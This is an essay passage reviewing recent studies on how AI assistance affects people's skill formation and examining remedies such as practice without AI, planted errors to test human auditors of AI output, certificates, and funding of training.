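In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half were a control group who wrote the code by hand, and the others could ask an AI assistant that could produce the correct code. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining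 errors, the part of the quiz closest to auditing.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz also came straight after a 35-minute task, so it is little evidence about skills that people build over years.

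*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a somewhat longer test, in which 55 students solved three problems using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code, compared with 69% for the web search group. Two days later, the ChatGPT group answered 39% of questions about the work correctly, compared with 52% for the web search group. Both groups forgot very little over those two days, so the difference arose while they were working.

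Harm from learning with AI is harder to find across whole courses. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. When students took the exam without AI, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than the others (95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher). When the AI group could also use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. On average, students who learned with AI knew about as much as the others, but an employer who saw only their AI-assisted work would think they knew far more.

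These averages may hide differences between students. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't prove that the help harmed them.

Data from ordinary AI use cannot yet fill the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning only on a small scale.

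### Practice without AI

The simplest remedy is to make people do some of the work without AI, but this may harm others. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, their overall detection rate would be about 0.8 points lower than if they always used it. On present evidence, it is doubtful that the practice would justify this loss for experienced doctors. Practice without AI seems more worthwhile for beginners, especially in fields such as programming, where an exercise can go wrong without hurting anyone.

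If temptation is part of the problem, removing the AI during practice may help, rather than just asking people to ignore it. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the patient researcher has to exert self-control for as long as the AI is available. Gao similarly concludes that giving more weight to exams without AI can correct for students learning too little because they overestimate AI's accuracy. The more they overestimate it, the more weight those exams should get.

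A better-designed AI could avoid some of the trade-off. Gao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better than a control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version did not give away solutions did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group on the exam. The researchers had also given that version the correct answers, so part of its advantage in practice came from making fewer mistakes.

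Trainees could also practice on simulated cases, which AI can produce cheaply. In one month, a trainee could see more faulty contracts than she would otherwise see in years. Catalini and colleagues favor simulation but see a limit, because an AI could learn to do any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly. Simulation can therefore teach people what is already known, but it can't take them beyond that.

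### Planted errors

Clients can measure an auditor's work by planting mistakes and counting how many she reports. Airports test baggage screeners this way, sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag. Suppose a client plants 20 mistakes among the year's contracts and requires the auditor to find at least 10. A trained auditor who catches 70% of mistakes passes 98% of the time, and one who catches 30% passes 5% of the time. The client can then pay for skill, because the test shows which auditors are likely to have it.

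This works just as well when real mistakes are rare. At a 0.2% error rate, the year's 2,000 contracts contain only about four real mistakes. With the planted ones, the reviewer sees a mistake roughly every 80 contracts instead of every 500, which may also keep her alert. The client can also estimate how many mistakes the AI made. If the reviewer finds 14 of the 20 planted mistakes and three real ones, there were probably about four real ones, so she may have missed one.

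A client that plants mistakes to test reviewers can plant only the kinds it knows about. The test won't include an error that every model makes and nobody has noticed, so a reviewer could score perfectly while missing that error every time. The best mistakes to plant are probably ones that earlier reviewers approved and somebody discovered much later. They also have to look natural, or reviewers will learn to recognize signs of planting instead of the errors themselves, and the client must be sure to remove them all afterward.

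### Certificates and who pays for training

Exams taken without AI can show that someone has the skill before a client hires them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming website that doesn't enforce limits on AI use, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a pattern of practice associated with AI was correlated with slower improvement, but this correlation didn't appear among those linked to the teams for two major contests that prohibit AI. The paper suggests that qualifying for such contests screens out people who let AI replace their practice and admits those who use it to practice better. The finding is a correlation among unusually committed programmers, but it supports the idea that a supervised test can distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks the same.

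A certificate shows what an auditor could do on the day of the exam, but not whether she read the four-hundredth contract as carefully as the first. Clients would still need to test her with planted errors or get a guarantee.

Certificates also affect who is willing to pay for training. A firm that spends $60,000 training a reviewer gets its money back only if she stays. Her employer has seen her work, but if rival firms can't tell how good she is, they have no reason to outbid it. The employer can then keep part of the $32,000 a year that her training is worth. Once she has a certificate that everyone trusts, she can demand most of that money, so she has more reason to pay for her own training and the firm has less.

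At an error rate of 0.2%, neither of them would pay $60,000 for a return of $3,200 a year. An organization responsible for many users, such as an insurer or the AI's developer, has more reason to pay. If each mistake the reviewer finds appears in the contracts of 100 clients, catching 1.6 extra mistakes a year is worth a total of $320,000 a year to those clients.
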